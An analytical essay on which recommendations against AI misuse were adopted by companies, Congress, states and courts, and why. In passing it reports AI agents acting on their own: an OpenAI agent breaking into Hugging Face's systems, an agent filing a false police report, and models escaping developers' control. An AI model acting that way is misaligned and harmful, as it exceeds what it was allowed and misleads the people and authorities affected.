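Bengio and colleagues report that in a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made sexual images of them without their consent. Such surveys depend on what people are willing to say, and some victims never find out.

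Remedies designed to expose forgeries do not address most of this harm. A girl suffers when classmates pass around a forged nude picture of her, even if they all know it is fake, so neither a detector nor a signed record from a camera helps her much. The report's appendix includes the question of whether governments should hold developers liable when people misuse their technology. That question has become more important, and the European ban on nudification tools is partly an answer to it.

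### From universities to companies

In 2018 it made sense to address advice to "AI researchers", who mostly published their methods and often their code. Within five years, companies had taken over the development of the most capable models. Stanford University's AI Index counted 32 significant machine-learning models from industry in 2022 and three from universities. Such counts depend on what the compilers consider significant, but the cost of the largest models also suggests a shift to industry. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

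Belfield's follow-up shows how easy it was to misread this trend. It pointed out that training AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017, had taken 300,000 times as much computation as training a famous image-recognition program of 2012. But it also emphasised that online courses, free software and rented computers were making it easier for anyone to build a working system. Both observations were correct. Ordinary systems became cheap, while the best ones became too expensive for almost everybody, including universities.

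Several recommendations therefore lost much of their intended audience. Professors can teach ethics and conferences can require impact statements, but neither has much control over a company that never submits its model's design for review. Researchers could also follow the advice to let concerns about misuse guide their work only if they could choose what to work on. Brundage and colleagues did expect large technology firms to protect their customers, but they largely set aside the dangers of concentrated power, which grew as fewer organisations could afford to compete.

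Other measures became easier to carry out or more important after the change. Red teaming is easier to require of a dozen companies than of thousands of laboratories, and governments can more easily track computing hardware when a few buyers need enormous amounts of it. Whistleblower protection became more important. A university researcher with a dangerous result could decide not to publish it, but an engineer who thinks her employer's model is dangerous usually cannot stop its release, so she has to persuade her managers or tell somebody outside the company.

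## Which features of a recommendation went with adoption

The move from universities to companies does not explain why the same companies took up some requests and neglected others. The leading Western developers all use red teams to attack their own models, for example, but pay only now and then for outsiders' reports of broken safeguards. Eight features of a recommendation might account for such differences:

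- Addressee: the proposers named the body or group that should act.
- Interest: the adopter stood to gain something besides less misuse.
- Cheap: the adopter needed little money or work, or its customers paid.
- Practice: people in the same field or a neighbouring one already did something similar.
- Text: the proposers supplied wording for a law or rule.
- Event: an incident or product launch had suddenly raised political attention to the problem.
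- No veto: no single member of the deciding body could block the measure.
- Office: one of the proposers later held a senior post at the body that acted or could have acted.

The table covers thirteen of the main measures proposed between 2015 and 2019, plus two smaller requests that nobody carried out, included because the weapons ban would otherwise be the only failure. A question mark means a reasonable person could answer either way.

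| Measure | Verdict | Addressee | Interest | Cheap | Practice | Text | Event | No veto | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Adopted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Central access to models | Adopted | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Examining export controls on AI tools | Adopted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Research on countering forged media | Adopted | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
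| Risk assessment before publication | Partly | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Funding only for applicants who explain misuse | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Confidential reporting of AI flaws | Partly | – | ? | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Monitoring of AI hardware | Partly | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
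| Security features in AI chips | Partly | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Bots that identify themselves | Partly | – | – | Yes | – | ? | ? | Yes | – |
| Halt to face recognition in sensitive settings | Partly | Yes | – | ? | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Ban on offensive autonomous weapons | Not adopted | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Commission on altered media and other subjects | Not adopted | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
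| Pentagon request for information on dual-use AI | Not adopted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |

All four fully adopted measures were cheap, resembled an existing practice and faced no veto. Five of the other measures shared all three features, including two that nobody carried out. These features may make adoption more likely, but they do not guarantee it.

The recommendations for red teaming and for a Pentagon request for information match on all eight features, yet every leading Western developer does red teaming, while the Pentagon never issued the request. The features therefore cannot explain the difference. Perhaps the Pentagon learned what it wanted in private meetings, or the officials who read Allen and Chan's study were busy with other things.

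### Interest and cost

The simplest explanation of adoption is that organisations do what suits them:

1. Adopting a measure costs money, time or control.
2. An organisation that is free to refuse usually will, unless it gains more than it loses.
3. Less misuse is seldom enough of a gain, because most of the benefit goes to other people.
4. The measures that spread will therefore be cheap, or bring the adopter some other benefit.

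Central access and selective sharing fit this argument well. The same companies provide both, in much the same technical way. Central access, which brings in paying customers, has become normal. Only a few companies practice selective sharing, which turns customers away, and they do so for only a few models.

The Pentagon's request for information is the clearest exception, since it would have taken little staff time and produced useful information. The second premise is also harder to apply when the adopter is a legislature. California's lawmakers gave up almost nothing when they protected whistleblowers at AI companies, because the burden falls on the companies. Companies can lobby against such a law and make it politically harder to support, but the first premise concerns a different kind of burden.

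Explaining adoption by self-interest can also become circular, because once a company adopts a measure, it is easy to decide that the measure must have been in its interest. Evidence of that interest has to date from before the decision or close to it. Such evidence exists for central access, since OpenAI named revenue as a motive when it launched its API.

### Something to copy

An organisation that copies an existing routine can hire people who know it and predict what it will cost. For a new routine, someone has to invent it first, usually alongside other work. On this view, recommendations that an organisation can meet by copying an existing routine should succeed more often.

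OpenAI's bounty programme of April 2023 is a good test because it treated two kinds of flaw differently at the same company on the same date. It paid for reports of ordinary security holes, for which the software industry had long had rules and price lists, but excluded ways around a model's safeguards, which had no established routine.

Risk assessment before publication is the best counterexample to this explanation, because AI researchers adopted it only in part even though it had a model in computer security. The routine did not transfer well because it relies on patching the flaw, and people's vulnerability to forged video can't be patched. A practice to copy probably helps only when the new problem is similar enough to the old one.

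### Named addressees and vague wording

A recommendation should also be more likely to be adopted if it names who should act. Officials whose agency is named know the job is theirs, and some who would otherwise have left it to others should act because outsiders can later ask why nothing happened. Allen and Chan named two agencies that should work on forged media, and both eventually published guidance. The recommendation to put security features into AI chips named nobody in particular, and manufacturers have added them only where customers wanted them. But central access spread even though no one was named to provide it, and the Pentagon ignored a request that named it.

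Precise requests are also at a disadvantage in any such count, because it is easy to see when they have failed. Suppose three reports of 2018 had made these requests about AI hardware:

- Governments should pay attention to AI hardware.
- Governments should monitor AI hardware.
- An international body should keep a register of AI chips and their owners.

By late 2026 governments had adopted the first request, partly adopted the second and not adopted the third. Only the second resembles what Brundage and colleagues raised. The United States licenses many chip exports, and no international register exists. All three verdicts rest on these facts and differ only because the requests are worded differently.

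The table therefore leaves out the request that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, which would have been an easy success. A finding that vague requests did better than precise ones would mostly reflect how little it takes to satisfy a vague request. If precision makes a request harder to count as adopted, naming an addressee may help more than the table suggests.

Vague wording causes the same trouble after a request becomes law. In the defence act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to create "governance structures" for its AI models without defining the term. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warn in *The NDAA* that such vagueness, together with long deadlines, could make it hard for Congress to assess progress.

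### Events and vetoes

Legislators have little time, but an incident can make a neglected subject a priority, and they can act quickly if a proposal is already available. Whistleblower protection and safe harbours for outside testers illustrate this. Both would reduce AI companies' control over who exposes their faults. The scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024 drew attention to whistleblowers, and California protected some of them the next year. No comparable scandal drew attention to outside testers, who still depend largely on each company's terms of service.

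An incident was neither necessary nor sufficient for a recommendation to be adopted. Deepfakes appeared a few months after Chessen proposed a commission on altered media, and Congress held hearings on them but never created the commission. Red teaming and central access spread through the industry without any particular incident. AI incidents are also so common that one can be found shortly before almost any law. An incident is persuasive as a cause only if the people who made the decision referred to it, as the campaigners and sponsors behind the TAKE IT DOWN Act did when they cited teenage victims.

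The veto column depends on one case, the weapons ban, which also lacks every other feature in the table, so the column adds nothing to the comparison of Geneva with the city councils. The column also makes ordinary legislatures look simpler than they are. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Cyberspace Solarium Commission had sought 180 approvals from committees and subcommittees to get its recommendations into one year's defence act. Many committee chairs could have kept a particular recommendation out of the act, even though no single member of Congress could have stopped the act itself.

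### The National Security Commission on AI

Hardly any of the fifteen measures came with a draft law. Toby Walsh's suggested rule for bots, a single sentence, comes closest. The first-wave reports therefore cannot show whether providing draft legal text helps adoption. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which worked from 2019 to 2021, is a useful comparison because it wrote much legal text and its readers could pass it into law.

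Congress created the commission (NSCAI) in the defence act for 2019. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives in 2020, the chair introduced it as "a commission created by this committee". Its fifteen members included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Their report was not due until March 2021, but in its submission of March 2020 the commission said it would publish recommendations every quarter, partly because of the timetable for the budget and defence legislation. The president had just sent Congress a budget request, so members of Congress were deciding what to authorise and fund for the following year.

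The commission also tried to leave legislators little to draft. One of its clauses would have given the defence secretary a year to add questions on computational thinking to the aptitude test for military recruits. Another would have created part-time research jobs in government laboratories for professors, and specified that the Department of Energy should start with at least ten.

Some of this wording reappeared in Congress. The heading of the clause on jobs for professors included the phrase "part-time and term employment of university professors and students". A House committee's version of the 2021 defence bill, reproduced by Bill Sponsor, uses the same phrase in a section heading, but places the jobs in the Pentagon's research organisations. The committee's version was not the final law, but borrowed wording is much better evidence of influence than anything known for Allen and Chan.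 Congress did put the evaluation of recruits' computational thinking into the act, according to *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an item in the AI newsletter The Batch.

Congress then required the defence secretary to report every year for two years on each recommendation that concerned the Pentagon (ETO AGORA, *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*). The report had to give a timetable and the resources needed for each recommendation the secretary accepted, and reasons for each one the secretary rejected.

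#### The figure of 190

Writers often repeat that the commission's recommendations went into more than 190 laws in 2021. The Batch put it that way when relaying an article in *Wired*. The figure can't be right as a count of federal laws. The Congress that began in January 2021 passed fewer than 100 laws that year on all subjects, and adding the laws from the previous Congress that took effect in January still leaves the total well under 190.

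The Batch's figure of 190 makes more sense as a count of provisions, the separate sections of a law. A single defence act has hundreds. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021) made this distinction when it announced that 27 provisions in one act drew on 25 of its recommendations. But The Batch does not list the items, and some may have been provisions in bills that Congress had not yet passed.

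A smaller figure has better support. ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* reports that the commission said "over 19" of its recommendations were in the 2021 defence act. Its former spokesperson gave The Batch the number 19. Somebody may have turned "over 19" into "over 190" by adding a zero, though there is no direct evidence of that. By December 2024 Congress and the executive branch had reportedly carried out about a fifth of all the commission's recommendations.

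#### Why some of its requests succeeded

Legislators lack time and technical staff. A finished clause reduces their need for both, and they can put a proposal straight into a bill if it arrives while they are writing one. Proposals with finished clauses and good timing should therefore do better than others, and the commission seems to support this argument.

But the commission had nearly every other advantage as well. The committees that received its advice had asked for it. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanks government departments for lending the commission civilian and military staff, so some recommendations may have started with the officials who later carried them out. After the final report, the commission kept campaigning for its proposals, and Defense Daily reported that the commissioners would concentrate on the next defence act.

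Its advice was also mostly welcome to the people who received it. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Written Testimony*, told Congress that a global ban on autonomous weapons was neither feasible nor in America's current interest, which was already the Pentagon's view. EPIC, a privacy group that had sued the commission to make it hold open meetings, pointed out in *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) that the final report proposed safeguards but no binding limits on the use of AI. If the commission had asked the Pentagon to give up a weapon, none of its clauses might have passed, even if they had been equally well drafted.

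The commission's own requests can be compared with each other, since the author, reader and period are roughly the same but the price varies enormously. Questions for military recruits cost little, and Congress ordered them within a year. The commission also wanted government spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. In 2024 the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* was still encouraging Congress to reach that level as soon as possible. This is the best evidence in the whole comparison that cost matters, though the two requests also differ in how many committees had to agree.

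A provision can be easy to adopt because it requires very little. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, says in *Defense Management* that the Pentagon counted 513 new reports that Congress required from it in budget year 2000 and 1,429 in 2020. An advocate who gets a reporting requirement into law has had a recommendation adopted, but the requirement may only add to someone's workload.

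The defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials on advanced AI by 1 April. The advocacy group ARI says it helped to shape the text, and its *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* presents the committee as a success for the group. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed. The Pentagon did not have to announce the committee, so it may have met in private. The law gave it no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months.

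### An experiment with state legislators

The outcomes compared so far each had many causes. One field experiment avoided that problem by randomizing what legislators received. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who direct a research group on AI governance at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email the offices of essentially every US state legislator, more than 7,300 in all.

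The researchers sent six versions of the email. The control version gave only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. Other versions offered either expert information, with a fact sheet, or a narrative. One narrative was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, the Detroit man whom police wrongly arrested because of face recognition. The researchers also varied whether the message was about economics and geopolitics or social and ethical effects. Every email included an invitation to a free webinar in December 2021.

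Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if somebody there clicked on the fact sheet or story, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Narratives raised engagement by 30% compared with the control, and the researchers concluded that they were at least as effective as expert information. Messages about ethical effects did as well as those about economics, regardless of the legislator's party.

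The 30% is a relative increase. For example, if five in a hundred offices had responded to the control email, between six and seven would have responded to a narrative. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage. So were offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, although they presumably needed the help least.

Clicks do not show whether a state will adopt a recommendation. For a state to pass a law, somebody has to draft a bill, a member has to sponsor it, committees and both chambers usually have to approve it, and the governor has to sign it or let it pass. Opponents can organise at each of these steps, but they do not lobby against webinars. The person who clicked may also have been an aide with no say in the decision. A story about a wrongful arrest could attract clicks because it is interesting, while the bill it supports loses votes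 because the police object.

The experiment also compared ways of presenting a subject, and did not ask legislators to adopt any particular measure. It is good evidence that a story can get an office's attention about as well as a fact sheet, but only weak evidence that triggering events cause laws, since reading about an incident in an email is very different from facing voters after one.

### Where the authors went

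Several people who worked on the early reports later reached positions where they could act on them. Their success suggests another explanation:

1. The authors of a report believe in its recommendations.
2. Some of them later get posts with power over the organisations concerned.
3. People with such power tend to do what they believe in.
4. A report whose authors rise will therefore see more of its recommendations adopted.

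Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Their co-author Miles Brundage spent six years at OpenAI and launched a nonprofit in January 2026 that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Allan Dafoe, another co-author, moved from Oxford to DeepMind, where he came to lead work on governance.

The link between adoption and having the 2018 report's authors in senior posts is clearest for a measure the report did not contain, a company policy tying safeguards to tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic published such a policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company had at least one of the report's 26 authors in a senior post at the time, and Dafoe co-wrote Google DeepMind's announcement. Meta, where none of the 26 is known to have held such a post, published its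 policy in February 2025. If the authors made a difference, it may have been through their general concern about misuse more than through any particular recommendation. But a company that worries about misuse is also more likely to hire such people, so the same pattern could appear even if they had changed nothing.

The authors' careers matter less for the adopted measures in the table. Microsoft set up its AI red team without any of them, and Meta also tests its own models by attacking them. Companies would have sold access to their models anyway because it was profitable.

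Authors who went into companies may have carried the report's ideas with them, or they may have recommended what they already meant to do. There is some evidence of the second for Clark and Amodei. OpenAI wrote in its charter of April 2018, two months after the report, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. It said the charter reflected a strategy it had refined over two years, which would mean it started before the Oxford workshop. The report may therefore have partly described plans OpenAI already had. Brundage is more likely to have brought in ideas from outside, since he chaired the workshop before he joined OpenAI, although the company presumably hired him because it liked the way he thought.

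Formal power can be weak, as Helen Toner's time on OpenAI's board shows. Toner, who co-wrote the 2018 report, joined the board in 2021. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within a week, and Toner left the board. The dispute was not about any of the 2018 recommendations, but a director who cannot replace the chief executive probably cannot impose an unpopular safety rule either.

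Jason Matheny, who commissioned Allen and Chan's study but wrote none of the early reports, left the White House for RAND, which he has headed since 2022. *Politico* reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting duties for developers. This is a stronger example than most of someone carrying a concern from one post to the next. But such results can be undone quickly, as this one was when President Trump revoked the order.

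Recommendations written by officeholders aren't always adopted either. The House Armed Services Committee's Future of Defense Task Force consisted of members of Congress, who could put their recommendations into bills themselves. According to its *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (2023), after about a year and a half the government had fully or nearly fully carried out 14 of the 55 recommendations and made some progress on another 34.

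### What fifteen cases can support

Eight yes-or-no features can combine in 256 ways, but the table has only fifteen rows. Many of the features also occur together. All five measures whose proposers later held office resembled an existing practice and faced no veto, so the table cannot separate the effect of the proposers' careers from the effects of those two features. The rows are not independent either, since eight of the measures appear in a single report, by Brundage and colleagues.

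Chance could easily have produced most of the patterns. If four of the fifteen measures had been adopted at random, the probability that all four would come from the ten that were clearly cheap is 210 in 1,365, or about 15%. With eight features to compare, it would be surprising if none showed such a pattern.

A bigger problem is that whoever filled in the other columns already knew the verdicts. The interest column shows how much this can matter. Six measures clearly benefited the adopter, including three of the four that were fully adopted. Four measures drawn at random would include at least three of those six about 14% of the time. Research on forged media has a question mark, because agencies might have wanted it for their own work. If that became a "yes", all four adopted measures would be among seven that benefited the adopter, and the probability of this happening by chance would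 be less than 3%, low enough to count as statistically significant in many journals. Somebody who already knew that Congress had funded the research could easily choose "yes" without noticing the bias.

A better study would need far more recommendations. To have a good chance of detecting a feature that raises full adoption from 30% to 50%, it would need about 90 recommendations with the feature and 90 without it. Reports on AI misuse from these five years do not contain that many clear requests, so the sample would have to include other dual-use fields, such as biotechnology and computer security. The researchers would choose the reports by a fixed rule and include every recommendation in them.

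One team would then record the features using only documents from before each report's publication, including the adopter's budgets and draft plans, which could show whether it already intended to act. A second team, which had not seen the first team's records, would judge adoption at fixed intervals, perhaps two, five and eight years later, so that measures like the bans in New Orleans and Virginia did not count as lasting successes. Two people would make each judgment separately and publish how often they disagreed.

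The study would also need to include measures that nobody had recommended. If governments adopted those at the same rate as the recommended ones, the reports would have made no difference, even if that rate was high.

An advocacy group could test the effect of ready legal text by choosing at random which states' legislators receive a draft bill and which receive only a summary of the same proposal. It would have to assign whole states, because legislators in the same state talk to each other. That would leave at most 50 states to compare instead of 7,300 legislators, too few to detect a modest effect on laws passed. Researchers could first count how many legislators introduced a bill and measure how much of the draft's wording they used, which would still be much closer to adoption than a click.

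## What present-day advocates can infer

Nobody has run such a study, but people who want new rules against AI misuse have to choose their methods now. The record since 2015 most naturally suggests five approaches: writing the legal text early and waiting for an incident, working through companies, attaching measures to a must-pass bill, choosing a forum where one opponent cannot block a decision, and accepting a weak version now. Each had at least one prominent test in 2025 or 2026. Prominent cases are not a fair sample, so they are more useful for learning how an approach can fail than for estimating how often it works.

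### Text written before the incident

The main earlier evidence for drafting in advance comes from the National Security Commission on AI, some of whose wording reappeared in Congress.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill. They introduced it as the FRONTIER Act in July, the same month an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that by late August another congressman, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September and wanted to add language on containing AI systems. Having a bill to amend must have saved time. But the existing text did not address the problem raised by the break-in to his satisfaction, and the bill had not become law by early December.

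Some state legislators now work on AI bills together. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* describes a private group of nine members from seven states who share and adapt bill language. Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, founded it because lobbyists were going from state to state and sometimes telling people different things. The group also makes members less isolated, since often only one or two people in a state legislature lead on AI. California, New York and Illinois all have members in the group and laws on the most advanced models, but they also have Democratic majorities and might have passed those laws without the group.

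Anthropic has also drafted federal legislation. Politico published the company's confidential draft bill on 16 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government. Cimino said policymakers had wanted to see what Anthropic's ideas would look like as a bill, which is fairly direct evidence that policymakers value finished text.

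Legislators also learn from a draft how little its author would settle for. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic was offering less than the FRONTIER Act when Congress might have accepted more. Obernolte and Trahan had written their bill before most of that summer's incidents made AI safety a prominent political issue. Anyone who keeps a draft ready for an incident should therefore check, when one occurs, whether they are still asking for enough.

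There is thus some support for drafting measures early, though none of it comes from the first wave. There is less support for waiting for an incident, since some measures spread without one and advocates cannot choose which incident will happen.

### Working through companies

The record supports this advice for measures a company can carry out itself and benefit from, such as red teaming. That support does not extend to relying on a company to change the law. Anthropic's draft is a good test because two of the 2018 report's authors helped found the company.

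Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could block a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

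Independent evaluators would examine the models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected to the draft's instructions for the court. A judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This wording favours the company, even though the judge would hear about that harm anyway, because the government would have to prove a grave danger to win.

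Requiring a court order is easier to defend. Before the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, a judge could have asked the government for its evidence. But a court procedure takes time, and the delay matters most when the danger is imminent.

Hashim also found parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on companies' security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the wording on which state laws the bill would override, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. The company did ask Congress to regulate it, in some respects more strictly than the main bill would, but it protected itself most on the question of who could stop it from releasing a model, where regulation could hurt it most. This fits the explanation that companies adopt recommendations out of self-interest, and it is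 a reason not to leave such rules to companies, even ones whose founders worry about misuse.

Companies that jointly restrain themselves also run a legal risk. In September 2026 a customer lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The lawsuit may fail, but it could make company lawyers wary of any joint promise to hold back.

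Advocates who follow companies' interests sometimes end up with ineffective measures. For example, the standard sentence that ICML supplies for impact statements is convenient for everyone and probably prevents nothing. But a measure can suit a company and still work, as red teaming seems to have done by making models' safeguards much slower to break. Governments can also change what suits a company by fining those that do not test their models. Before celebrating an agreement, an advocate can ask what the company will now do differently, because an agreement that changes nothing is not worth giving up another demand for.

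### The defence act as a vehicle

A clause in the yearly defence act does not need to pass as a separate bill. The act for 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many meant to speed up the Pentagon's use of it, according to Basumallik and colleagues. They also cite a much older success, the Nunn-Lugar programme, which began as a proposed amendment to a defence act and helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons of mass destruction.

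The record supports using this route to get text into law, especially text about the Pentagon. However, although Congress has to pass the act, it can drop any particular clause. Shortly before passing the act for 2026, it dropped a proposal to override state AI laws, which relieved supporters of those laws. It also dropped the chip measure that Nvidia had lobbied against, which was a loss for supporters of chip controls. Both sides can use the act, and Basumallik and colleagues thought that opponents of state laws might try again in the one for 2027. The full House and the Senate's armed services committee had passed their versions of that act by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), but it was not yet law in early December.

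Clauses that make it into law may still have little effect. The 2026 act gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Companies release new models several times a year, so the Pentagon could replace some systems before their assessments are due. A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. A powerful hacking tool used by 50 specialists would therefore not have to be assessed, although its misuse could do far more damage than misuse of an office assistant with thousands of users.

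That is an example of a broader objection, that adoption may not reduce harm. Nothing in the record refutes it, because hardly anyone has studied the effects of these measures. The best reply is that a rule can't reduce harm until somebody adopts it. But advocates who accept this reply should also ask for a way to find out whether the measure works. For the Pentagon's assessments, that might be a yearly count of how many serious flaws turned up and how many the department fixed.

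### Forums where one opponent cannot block

The contrast between the city bans on face recognition and the weapons talks in Geneva suggests that advocates are more likely to get a decision from a forum where no one has a veto. That decision may not last, or bind the people who matter most.

Courts are such a forum, since one judge can order a company to stop something without a legislative vote. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They relied on California's law against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

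Unusually, the nonprofits base part of their argument on the companies' own words. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning, in its filing to go public, that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also lists incidents in which AI agents acted on their own, including one in which an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Most of these incidents involved no human attacker, but the nonprofits also name AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons among the dangers. No court is known to have ordered a halt.

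State governments have used the courts as well. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked the judge in September to forbid it from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. In October eight other states sued the company, seeking penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI could ensure they were aligned with human values.

After Florida's September request, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, because incidents over the summer had already given OpenAI its own reasons to stop. The pause is also voluntary, so OpenAI can end it whenever it likes.

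Opponents can also take away a forum's power. The June draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have let federal law override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Anthropic's draft would go further in one respect, by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That could rule out the kind of order the nonprofits want in San Francisco.

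Another limit is that a majority that can pass a rule can also delay it, as happened in the European Union. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and police searches of recorded footage. An amendment that took effect six days earlier moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also gave AI inside products that already have their own safety laws another year, until August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. That is a reasonable ground for some delay, but people judged by systems such as those used in hiring will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections.

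The same amendment contained both the new ban on nudification tools and a long delay for other safeguards. Legislators had to finish it before the August deadline to postpone those duties in time, so the ban was in a bill that was almost sure to pass.

### Accepting a weak version now

Congress has tightened its oversight of autonomous weapons in small steps. The defence act for 2024 required the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changed its policy on them. The act for 2025 added annual reports on the weapons it approves and deploys, and the act for 2026 required the department to notify Congress, with reasons, each time it waives the policy. Both chambers' drafts for 2027 would set some requirements for the policy's contents. This is good evidence that a weak measure can lead to a stronger one, though through the 2026 act Congress had gained only information and had set no new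 limits on the weapons.

Other measures have become weaker, including the NeurIPS impact statements and Virginia's limits on police face recognition. The record includes no comparison with places that rejected a weak version and held out for a strong one, so it cannot show whether holding out usually works better than accepting the weak version.

Whether the weak version blocks stronger rules seems to matter a great deal. The early defence clauses did not stop Congress from adding more. Anthropic's draft would override many state safety laws and, as Hashim pointed out, would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules. Cimino said the draft translated some of the company's ideas but left out other things the company hoped to see in law. Mowshowitz replied that the draft would be unacceptable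 even as a compromise.

Bores and a co-sponsor faced a similar choice with the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. They considered its section on outside audits too weak. Fellow members of the state legislators' group feared that lobbyists elsewhere would treat it as the most that any state should ask for, so the sponsors took it out and saved it for another bill. New York thus gave up a weak audit rule for the sake of other states, a loss that is easy to overlook because the benefit is uncertain. The sponsors still passed the rest of the act, which shows that advocates can accept a weak bill without accepting every weak clause in it.

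### Demands that nobody adopts

Advocates who want a halt to AI development could object to this way of choosing tactics. A demand that fails may still make a milder proposal look reasonable, so a campaign can succeed even if its own recommendation is recorded as "not adopted". The history of face recognition is consistent with this, since Microsoft proposed its legal limits seven months after the ACLU made a much stronger demand to Amazon.

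The story also fits a company that wanted mild rules in place before anyone passed strict ones, a motive it would have had even if the ACLU had asked for less. A radical demand can also backfire by letting opponents portray every proposal as a step towards a ban. The claim that a failed demand was useful needs evidence, such as legislators who say they accepted a compromise to avoid the stricter measure. No such evidence is known for the first-wave reports, so the record neither supports nor undermines asking for more than anyone will grant. The November lawsuit is too recent to provide evidence either way.

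### More partisan and better funded

Advice from 2018 may also be outdated because the politics have changed. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how American states made AI policy between 2019 and 2022. They surveyed state legislators' offices and used hearings, testimony and votes to examine laws in three states. The table counts the Illinois law and its later amendment separately.

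| Law | What it did | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened software that scores defendants before trial to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Required notice and consent when AI reviews video job interviews | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made some employers that use AI in hiring report applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing for discrimination | Party lines |
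| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of face recognition by schools and police | Some Republicans in favour |

Jacobson and colleagues identified four things that can divide the parties: how people define the problem, how strict the remedy is, who speaks for and against it, and which existing area of politics it resembles. In Idaho, the sponsor first presented the bill as a remedy for racial bias and met resistance. It passed unanimously after he emphasised transparency and dropped a requirement that the software be free of bias. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, helped draft the bill. In Colorado, six academics spoke or wrote in favour of the face recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it. None of those academics had testified on the insurance bill, where ten insurance associations faced civil-rights and consumer groups.

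The survey found agreement on general questions. Of the legislators who answered, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. They disagreed about methods and about some of the uses that the first-wave reports had discussed:

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
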